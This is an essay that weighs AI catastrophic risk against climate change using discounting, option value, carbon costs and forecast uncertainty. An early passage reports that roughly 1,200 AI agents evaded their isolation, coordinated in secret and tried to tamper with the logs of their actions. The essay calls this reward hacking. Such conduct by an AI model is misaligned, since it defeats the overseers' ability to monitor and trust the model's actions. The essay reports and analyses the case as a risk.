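Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that bottlenecks could prevent an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues discuss several of the same bottlenecks and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. But an outcome can be very uncertain without being very unlikely. Suppose someone thinks an intelligence explosion has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The combined chance is 1 in 200. To get down to one in a million, they would have to put both chances at, for example, 1 in 1,000. Not knowing how to build AGI doesn't justify that much confidence, because people who don't know how to build it also don't know how far away it is.

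### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
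|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models) (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data had needed at least one human intervention.

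An outside assessment of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The evaluation group METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. It had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

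These results make it hard to call the hope that AI will advance AI research "baseless". They show agents doing a large share of work that people have planned, but are weaker evidence that agents can decide what is worth trying. OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgement, and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

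None of this measures the chance of a catastrophe. A company could automate all its research and still produce AI that people control, especially if it also automated research on safety. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may surpass people in a few narrow fields long before it does in most others, which would give society more time to respond. People would lose control only if AI systems also acted against their developers' wishes and got past whatever was containing them.

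The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence on that point than any productivity figure. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Hattiangadi and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and point out that even Roomba vacuum cleaners do it. They are probably right that the agents had no human-like intentions, but software can do damage without intentions. Since reward hacking appears in both vacuum cleaners and advanced AI agents, it will probably appear in more capable agents too.

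### The climate cost of the AI race

Hattiangadi and colleagues also argue that the race to build AGI is itself a climate danger. They write that AI's energy demand will reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, that fossil fuels will probably supply most of the increase, and that this could hasten a climate tipping point. Even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, they see little reason to think it would arrive in time.

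The 3 percent figure is the approximate share of the world's electricity that all data centres, including those unrelated to AI, are projected to use in 2030. The International Energy Agency, whose projections Hopkins quotes, expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours that year, up from 485 in 2025. Since electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, data centres would account for well under 1 percent of total energy.

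Data centres now produce about 0.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the International Energy Agency thinks this might reach 1 percent by 2030. Energy use emits about 38 billion tonnes a year, so 1 percent is 380 million tonnes. That would cause about $22 billion of damage a year at DICE's price of $59 a tonne, or about $184 billion at $485 a tonne, the model's figure for a 1 percent discount rate. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies roughly $540 billion of American AI investment in 2026, so the climate damage could be a minor cost or a major one by comparison, depending on the discount rate.

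Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places than in others, and in Ireland they already use around 21 percent. Worldwide, electricity use by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50 percent in 2025.

The harm from data-centre emissions is easy to price, unlike the risk of extinction. Elsayed-Ali (2025) supports a targeted tax on these emissions, which the International Monetary Fund has recommended, and suggests that governments consider requiring new centres to include renewable energy. A carbon tax on everyone would price the same harm without singling out one industry. Neither tax would do much to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a data centre that runs on solar power can train the same models.

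AI's emissions are therefore a poor reason to reject the comparison. They give people worried about warming another reason to want a slower AI race, which many people worried about extinction already want.

### Competition for worry, attention and money

Critics often complain that alarm about AI takes attention and money away from problems already hurting people. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore the harms of data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

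The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In all the experiments, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

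The experiments did not test whether concern about AI reduces concern about climate change. The closest evidence comes from research on the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can worry only so much, so a new worry reduces older ones. The Covid pandemic was a good test of this idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents also rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid.

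Attention seems to be more limited than worry. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that as Covid took over the news and social media, people wrote less about climate change, although those who worried more about Covid did not worry less about the climate. Newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited, so a government can stop making time for climate change while voters still care about it.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that something like this happened in AI policy. Earlier US and EU documents on AI risk dealt with proven harms and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules American companies had accepted. The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show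 she would have been stricter without the warning. The example also concerns AI's present harms, so it is weak evidence about climate policy.

In 2023, alarm about AI had not displaced public concern about climate change. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) found that 64 percent of people in 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious global challenge, while 26 percent said the same of AI. The poll came three years before the warnings of autumn 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

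The worry about money is weaker, at least for now. If yearly spending on AI safety rose from its 2024 level of about $100 million to $1 billion, and every extra dollar came out of climate mitigation, climate budgets would shrink by less than half a percent. The worry would be stronger if spending reached Jones's trillions. The AI industry is a more serious competitor, because it needs some of the same capital, power lines and clean electricity that countries need to cut emissions.

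### Why people worried about AI dislike the comparison

Some of the people who take AI risk most seriously think the comparison makes it sound less dangerous than it is. They say climate change will not kill everyone and moves slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. Hopkins writes that there is "no version of 2027 where climate change ends civilization". A politician who hears that AI is like climate change may conclude there is time for decades of summits.

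This is a good objection to borrowing a timetable from climate policy, but a weaker one to comparing the risks at all, since a cost-benefit analyst can enter a different date and a different loss for each. Hopkins also had to compare them to find that speed is the main difference. People can also draw the opposite lesson from the slow response to warming, as Demis Hassabis did when he used it to argue for moving faster on AI.

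Hopkins also makes Hinton's point that people know the remedy for warming but not for AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people want). *Is AI safety the new climate change?* disputes the contrast, arguing that both are mainly policy problems, unsolved for lack of political will. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who five years earlier thought that solving misalignment would take deep new insights and has since become more optimistic. Even if he is right, safety researchers have nothing as well tested as replacing a coal plant with solar panels.

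A more practical worry is that the comparison will make AI a partisan issue in the United States, where Republicans who distrust climate policy might reject anything that resembles it. The public had not divided in this way by 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Half of all American adults held this view, up from 37 percent in 2021. The parties were much further apart on climate change in Pew's 2024 survey, in which 59 percent of Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans said that dealing with it should be a top priority.

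The two questions differ, and people concerned about AI in daily life may not be thinking of extinction. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants a law both parties could support.

AI risk may not stay less partisan than climate change, because politicians and commentators have begun to link the issues. President Trump has called concern about both a hoax, while Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. A 2026 cartoon by the conservative cartoonist Gary Varvel begins with Chicken Little, the character who thinks the sky is falling, crying out about global warming. News and Sentinel's *Op-ed* (2026) replies by defending concern about AI. Climate change was once less partisan too. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

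The polls can't show whether the comparison itself puts Republicans off. To find out, researchers could show one group a warning about AI and another group the same warning with a reference to climate change. Until someone has good evidence, people trying to persuade Republicans have a reason to choose another example, such as nuclear safety. That choice would have no bearing on whether the comparison is sound.

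### A climate sceptic's charge against governments

On December 4, 2026, Watts Up With That?, a website that disputes mainstream climate science, published the guest post *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change*, which compares the two risks. It argues that national interests largely determine how far governments depart from scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal".

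Someone can accept that governments follow their interests without accepting anything the website publishes about the climate. The charge of exaggeration has some truth. In 2023 President Biden called warming above 1.5 °C a more frightening threat than nuclear war, which goes well beyond what most climate scholars believe. But governments that exaggerated the danger for gain would presumably act as if it were large, and carbon prices are still far below the estimated harm from emissions, while national pledges fall short of the Paris targets.

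National interest is also a poor explanation for the differences between governments. The United States had the same oil, gas and AI companies under Biden as under Trump, yet Biden treated both risks as serious and Trump dismisses both, a change that party explains better. Britain has a strong interest in AI investment, but *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that its AI minister wants the country to take a lead on the technology's threats. Von der Leyen's 2023 speech doesn't fit a pattern of dismissal either.

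The theory fits the current American government better. Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026) compares Anthropic to Exxon, whose own scientists warned its executives around 1980 that fossil fuels could have catastrophic effects on the climate. In both cases, Americans came to see the company's product as essential to growth. A president who has promised voters plenty of fuel and AI has an obvious reason to play down the dangers of both. But that is an interest in dismissing climate risk, the reverse of what the guest post alleges.

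Companies and governments can also gain from alarm about AI. In *UN Tries to Insert itself into Calls for AI Regulation*, Worrall (2026), another writer on the same website, suspects that leading AI companies want red tape to keep out new competitors. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it to entrench American companies or escalate rivalry with China. A government that hosts the leading companies might therefore gain from playing the danger down or playing it up, so its national interest alone isn't enough to predict which it will do.

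The argument about incentives is most useful where evidence is scarce. According to a column in the Philippine Inquirer, climate change has measurable indicators, while countries compete even over how to define AI risk. Anyone can use the temperature record to check whether a minister has exaggerated how much the world has warmed, but no comparable record would show whether a minister has exaggerated or dismissed the chance that people will lose control of AI.

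## When the harm comes and what waiting costs

Waiting makes sense if the harm is far enough in the future, or if people use the time to learn something or make prevention cheaper. Climate economists have argued for decades about how much it matters that the harm is far off, mostly by debating the discount rate.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The usual formula for the discount rate, which economists trace to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, is the one in DICE:

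r = ρ + φg

As before, ρ is the rate of plain impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and φ (which many economists write as η) is how fast extra consumption loses its value.

In 2006 Nicholas Stern published the Stern Review, a long report for the British government in which he called for deep emissions cuts straight away. Nordhaus favoured a slow start, and most of their disagreement came from the values they put into this formula:

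| | ρ | φ | g | r | $1 trillion lost in 100 years is worth today | $1 trillion lost in 10 years is worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion | $870 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion | $585 billion |

Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person born in 2100 matters as much as one alive now, and that the only good reason to discount their well-being is that they may never exist. His 0.1 percent stands for the yearly chance that humanity dies out, which adds up to nearly 10 percent over a century. Ramsey had also called discounting for impatience "ethically indefensible".

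Nordhaus based his values on markets, where people show how they trade the present against the future when they save and invest. He chose values that match the returns they actually get, so that emissions cuts have to compete with ordinary investments. He also pointed out that, on Stern's values, people today should give up 56 percent of a year's consumption to prevent warming from lowering each year's consumption by 0.1 percent, starting two centuries from now and continuing forever.

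Stern has the better argument about ρ. Someone saving for their own retirement isn't deciding how much strangers in 2150 matter, and those strangers can't take part in today's markets. But ρ explains only 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gap between the two rates. The rest comes from assumptions about how rich people will become and how little a dollar will then matter to them, where Stern's position is weaker. The economist Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's ρ but objected to combining it with a φ of 1. In a simple economy where investments return 4 percent, those two values imply that people should save 97.5 percent of their income, which nobody does or thinks they should.

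### A century and a decade

Stern's values make a loss in a hundred years count 53 times as much as Nordhaus's do, but a loss in ten years only 1.5 times as much. Many of the people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within a decade or so. Over that period, the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's values matters far less than the disagreement over the probability of a catastrophe, with estimates running from "minuscule" to 25 percent.

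Discounting should matter even less for deaths. The discount rate includes φg because richer people care less about an extra dollar. But they care no less about staying alive, so they would pay more to avoid the same risk, which offsets the lower value of each dollar. With only ρ left, a death ten years from now counts for 99 percent of a death today on Stern's values and 86 percent on Nordhaus's.

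The old dispute over ρ returns for anyone who counts later generations, because extinction would eliminate all future well-being. If well-being continued at today's level forever, the whole future would be worth about 1,000 years of present well-being with ρ at 0.1 percent, and about 67 years with ρ at 1.5 percent. Although the catastrophe is close in both cases, the loss is fifteen times as large at the lower rate.

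It also returns for purely financial losses if AI makes the economy grow very fast. At 10 percent annual growth, as in Jones's example, Stern's formula gives a discount rate of 10.1 percent and Nordhaus's gives 21.5 percent. A $1 trillion loss in ten years would then be worth $382 billion today at Stern's rate or $143 billion at Nordhaus's. A financial crash matters less to people whom AI has made much richer, but this reasoning does not apply to extinction.

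### The price of a tonne in 2026

The dispute over discounting has narrowed, since Nordhaus now uses a ρ of 1 percent and a φ of 1.5. Economists have moved on to arguing about the damage itself. In the latest version of Nordhaus's model, the social cost of carbon on the best path was $59 a tonne in 2025. Kevin Rennert and colleagues estimated $185 in 2022. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) estimates more than $1,200.

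The jump comes from a different way of measuring harm. Most earlier studies compared a country's output in its hotter and cooler years, and found that a permanent rise of 1 °C would lower output by 1 to 3 percent. That method filters out anything that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead looked at times when the whole planet was unusually warm for natural reasons, such as El Niño, and traced what happened to output afterwards. In data on 173 countries since 1960, a shock scaled to 1 °C lowers world output per person by as much as 14 percent after six years. They calculate that a permanent rise of 1 °C would lower it by more than 20 percent.

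They think the difference arises because droughts, storms and extreme rain depend more on ocean and global air temperatures than on the weather in one country. Such extremes account for about half of the effect they find. When they feed local temperatures into the same model, the social cost of carbon falls to $149, close to the older estimates.

Natural swings in global temperature are small and brief, so Bilal and Känzig have to assume that large, lasting warming does proportionate harm. They also concede that their method captures adaptation only imperfectly. Their results imply that the world would be more than 20 percent richer today if it had not warmed between 1960 and 2019, which is hard to believe at first. They reply that a loss spread over sixty years is easy to miss among ordinary booms and recessions, which is possible but also makes the claim difficult to check. Their 95 percent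 range is $399 to $2,015 a tonne, and even the low end is more than six times Nordhaus's figure. Someone who gives the study only a one-in-four chance of being right should still raise their own estimate a lot.

Damage this large would also lower the discount rate. Bilal told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that people might still be richer in 2100 than they are now, but that they would be twice as rich without climate change. Suppose consumption would grow by 2 percent a year until 2100 without warming, and warming cuts the 2100 level by 53 percent, as in Bilal and Känzig's main scenario. Average growth falls to about 1 percent. With Nordhaus's older values for ρ and φ, the discount rate drops from 5.5 to 3.5 percent, and a $1 trillion loss in a century is worth $32 billion today instead of $4.7 billion. Economists who assume that future people will be rich enough to cope with the damage need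 to account for how much poorer the damage would make them.

The US government has moved in the opposite direction from this research. In 2023, under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a figure of $190 a tonne, and the White House told agencies to discount at 2 percent. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group that coordinated the federal estimate and brought back older guidance with rates of 3 and 7 percent. That May, his budget office told agencies to leave the cost of greenhouse gases out of their analyses except where a law requires it. The discount rate matters only in analyses that still count climate damage, where a $1 trillion loss a century away is worth $138 billion today at 2 percent and about $1.2 billion at 7 percent.

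### What waiting can teach

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why decision-makers should be wary of irreversible steps. Suppose developers want to build on a wilderness, and people will know better in ten years how much they value it. Waiting lets them use that knowledge to decide whether to build, while building now removes the choice. Keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called the option value, and an analyst who simply compares average gains and losses today will leave it out.

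In an invented example, deploying an AI system earns 10 a year for two years, but there is a 1-in-10 chance that the system is dangerous and causes an irreversible loss of 150.

| Choice | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Wait a year, find out, deploy only if it is safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 10 | −140 | −5 |

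Deploying now is worth 5, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting a year is better, at 9, because avoiding the loss outweighs giving up a year's earnings. But this is true only if people learn something during the year. If they don't, their best option after waiting is never to deploy, which is worth 0, so they should have deployed at the start.

Waiting is still better than deploying now if a year of testing would expose a dangerous system at least 71 percent of the time. Even with perfect testing, waiting is better only if the chance of disaster is above about 7 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, deploying now is worth 18.5 and waiting is worth 9.9. Advocates of a pause should be able to say what researchers would learn during it and how likely they are to learn it.

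Now suppose the harm is reversible. A dangerous system does 75 of damage a year, and people can switch it off after the first year. Deploying now is then worth 11.5, more than waiting, because people learn whether the system is safe by using it, and society can bear the damage if it is not.

### Forty years to adopt a new technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman build a model of a whole economy on this idea. It has many industries, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the industries that switched will be unable to go back. They show that society should adopt the new technology gradually, starting where the possible damage is smallest.

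In their numerical example, people initially put the chance that a disaster is coming at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the new technology then cannot stop using it. By their formula, the estimated chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, the last industries should adopt it after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, they should wait almost 60 years.

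In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, but only if the damage it could do is large. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement makes the disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the far future, where a few years' delay makes little difference. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

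Unregulated companies would adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it first in the wrong industries. A social media company, for example, could profit from spreading disinformation that does terrible harm to a democracy. A single tax on using AI could slow adoption everywhere but couldn't change which industries adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous ones.

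The 40 or 60 years are not advice about AI. The example assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain nothing at first and waiting sacrifices very little. By my calculation from the formula, no industry should switch for about 18 years in the slower case or 9 in the faster one. The model also fails if the technology improves faster than the 4 percent discount rate, so it can't be applied to the 10 percent growth that Jones considers.

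Its most important assumption is that people learn just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2025) instead assumes that regulators learn about harms by watching AI in use. Faster adoption is then usually better, especially if people can undo it. Each assumption fits some dangers. Researchers probably couldn't have predicted in a laboratory how chatbots would affect lonely teenagers, but they can find out whether a model can help design a virus before releasing the model. Developers can also release a model to a few users first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026, and get some of the information without most of the exposure.

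### Delaying the technology or delaying the rule

Supporters of an AI pause use option value to make their case, and opponents of early regulation can do the same. Both are right to ask whether AI development or regulation would be harder to undo.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall them all. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to delay publishing weights than to delay a release on the developer's own computers. Laws can also be hard to reverse, because companies invest in complying with them and those that do well under them lobby to keep them. But legislators can make a law easier to undo by giving it an expiry date, which nobody can do for a pathogen or a published model.

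If an AI catastrophe could be permanent, a rule is therefore usually easier to reverse than the harm. Ordinary harms, such as those from biased hiring software, may be easier to reverse than a rule, and waiting for evidence before legislating is sensible. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That depends on the company being able to pay for the harm and on someone surviving to sue.

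In climate policy, too, both acting and waiting have effects that can't be undone. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and a country that closes a coal plant early and builds a replacement can't get that money back. But a country can recover more easily from losing money than from losing a stable climate, so the comparison still favours acting, though less strongly than if only the emissions were permanent.

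### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

AI systems change while people are learning about them. METR measures their progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023.

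The doubling time seems fairly reliable, but the horizons themselves less so. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. A plausible systematic error could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

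*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with what companies report about their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task length is 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so some gap is expected, but one this large should make people careful about using the chart to predict dates. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have drawn the opposite conclusion from METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI.

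The length of the tasks a model can complete does not measure how dangerous it is. A model that can finish a month-long software project may do exactly what its users want and stay under their control, while an attacker might need only ten minutes of the right help. The tests also consist largely of software tasks and reveal little about whether a model would deceive anyone.

The pace matters to the case for waiting. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and the trend continues, AI will by then be able to do tasks about a hundred times as long. Evidence about the models that prompted the law might no longer apply to the ones it governs. People who want to regulate only after seeing harm could agree on the response in advance, for instance by passing a law that requires stricter containment as soon as a model passes a certain test. Waiting until after the harm to start planning a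 response is much harder to defend for AI than it was for carbon emissions in 1992.

### What delay has added to the climate bill

Greenhouse gas emissions have changed slowly by comparison. They were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, and have grown 0.8 percent a year since 2016. To follow UNEP's lowest remaining path, on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C, countries must cut emissions by 18 percent by 2030 and 69 percent by 2040. Their new pledges add up to a cut of 5–8 percent by 2030.

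Delay makes the required cuts steeper. Cutting emissions to 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035 requires reductions of about 5.8 percent a year. If emissions stay flat until 2030, reaching the same level by 2035 would require reductions of about 11 percent a year, and total emissions would still be higher. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UN report, blames decades of delay for the current situation (quoted in Shah (2026), *Five Facts You Need To Know*).

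UNEP's measure of the shortfall can hide the effect of delay, because the gap shrank when UNEP had to give up on a harder target. Countries' pledges would fall 25 billion tonnes short in 2035 on the old path, which assumed that cuts began in 2020, and 16 billion tonnes short on the new path, which starts in 2025 and allows more overshoot, according to figures reprinted by Desdemona Despair.

Every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. At 2.6 °C of warming, another 0.1 °C would cost about 0.2 percent of world output a year by DICE's damage formula, or about 2 percent by Bilal and Känzig's estimate. People could bring the temperature back down later, but that would not restore lost coral reefs, and according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), each 0.1 °C of cooling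 would require removing about five years' worth of today's carbon dioxide emissions from the air and storing it permanently.

The cost of waiting on climate change builds up fairly steadily, and economists can roughly estimate it for each year. With AI, five more years without precautions might do no harm, or might include the catastrophe. An analyst can still calculate the average loss across those outcomes, but nobody will be able to observe it building up.

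### Who made solar power cheap

The strongest practical argument for waiting on climate change was that clean energy would get cheaper, and it did. But solar panels got cheaper as more were made, not simply as time passed. Their price has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled, and for decades hardly anyone would have bought them without government help. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. From 2000, Germany guaranteed people who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet the demand.

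The MIT researchers Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Publicly funded research accounted for some of the rest, and some would have happened anyway.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can easily miss that early purchases of a technology make later ones cheaper. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide with a new technology costs $300 today, and that each doubling of production cuts the cost by a fifth. At a social cost of carbon of $59, the first purchases appear to lose $241 a tonne. After eight doublings the cost is about $50, and the technology passes the test. But if every government waits for that price before buying, production never doubles and the cost doesn't fall. The analysis therefore has to credit the first buyers with some of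 what later buyers save.

AI safety may also get cheaper with practice. Companies will probably get better at containing AI agents by doing it, and governments will get better at testing models by testing them. Nobody has measured how fast these costs fall, so the comparison with solar power can't be used to set a budget, but it does suggest what kind of early action to try. Germany made solar power cheaper by paying for panels, and banning coal in 2000 would have been a far more expensive way to start. Governments can likewise pay for safety research and better tests now, before deciding whether to restrict AI.

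## How well the odds are known

Climate forecasts rest on better evidence than forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but much of this advantage disappears when economists try to estimate the monetary cost of warming.

### From carbon dioxide to degrees

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it radiates that much more energy into space. The warming at that point is called the climate sensitivity. If the planet radiates 1.3 watts more for each degree of warming, the sensitivity is 3 °C. At 1.8 watts per degree it is 2.2 °C, and at 0.8 watts it is 4.9 °C. Subtracting half a watt therefore changes the sensitivity more than twice as much as adding half a watt, which helps explain why scientists find high values hard to rule out.

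The latest range comes from the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* by Allan, Arias and colleagues, published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. It gives a best estimate of 3 °C, with at least a two-in-three chance that the true value is between 2.5 and 4 °C and at least a nine-in-ten chance that it is between 2 and 5 °C. The studies that Weitzman averaged gave a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C, so the very high values he worried about now look less likely, although the IPCC has only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C.

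The IPCC combined several kinds of evidence, including ancient climates and the warming since the 19th century. Climate models alone would have given a wider range. On average, the latest models reproduce past temperatures to within 0.2 °C for most of the period since 1850, but some simulate too much or too little warming. The IPCC therefore used past warming to adjust the models' projections.

Predicting future warming is a harder test for climate models than reproducing past warming, which modellers already know. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections that scientists made between 1970 and 2007 with what happened up to 2017. Ten closely matched the observed warming, according to NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right*. Some of the others modelled the physics correctly but used emissions estimates that turned out to be wrong. The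 researchers then corrected for actual carbon dioxide levels and other influences, and found that 14 matched, with no general tendency to predict too much or too little warming.

The models do worse on the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the sun and the energy leaving. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared 30 models with observations and found that most understate how fast the imbalance has grown. For 1985–2025, 22 of the 30 were inconsistent with the measured trend. Models with a climate sensitivity of 3–5 °C came closest to the imbalance's actual size. In 2025, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that models with low sensitivity fit the satellite data poorly. According to CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, this makes the lower half of the IPCC's sensitivity range less likely. The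 models may therefore be somewhat too optimistic, but scientists could discover this because satellites measure the imbalance directly.

### From degrees to dollars

Economists have no comparable way to check their estimates of damage, as a recent dispute shows. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study in *Nature* based on regional records of weather and economic growth. They projected that by mid-century incomes would be 19 percent lower than without further warming, a loss of $38 trillion a year, or six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. A network of central banks and financial supervisors used the study in its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

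*Nature* published two critiques of the study by Kotz and colleagues in August 2025. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that faulty figures for Uzbekistan had greatly inflated the study's result. It projected a 62 percent loss of output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies, but without Uzbekistan the estimate was close to those of the earlier studies, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Christof Schötz argued that regions' economies rise and fall together, so the data contained less independent information than Kotz and colleagues had assumed. Once he corrected for this, their results were no longer statistically significant.

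Kotz and colleagues fixed the data, changed their method and got a loss of 17 percent, or $32 trillion a year, according to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction. The researchers retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, and said they would submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many of the links between regions.

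The small change from 19 to 17 percent is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the range of uncertainty widened and the researchers had to change their method as well as the data. But the retraction doesn't show that the damage will be small. Even a third of the original figure for 2100 would be about 20 percent of world output.

The top of the IPCC's very likely range for climate sensitivity is 2.5 times the bottom, but Bilal and Känzig's estimate of the social cost of carbon is about 20 times Barrage and Nordhaus's. Someone who rejects cost-benefit analysis of AI because its inputs are uncertain should therefore also be wary of precise carbon prices, though not of the claim that emissions warm the planet.

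### The main estimates for AI

The best-known figures for AI come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but some researchers gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The question includes outcomes in which people are severely disempowered but stay alive, so an analyst who multiplies the answer by the value of a life treats disempowerment as death.

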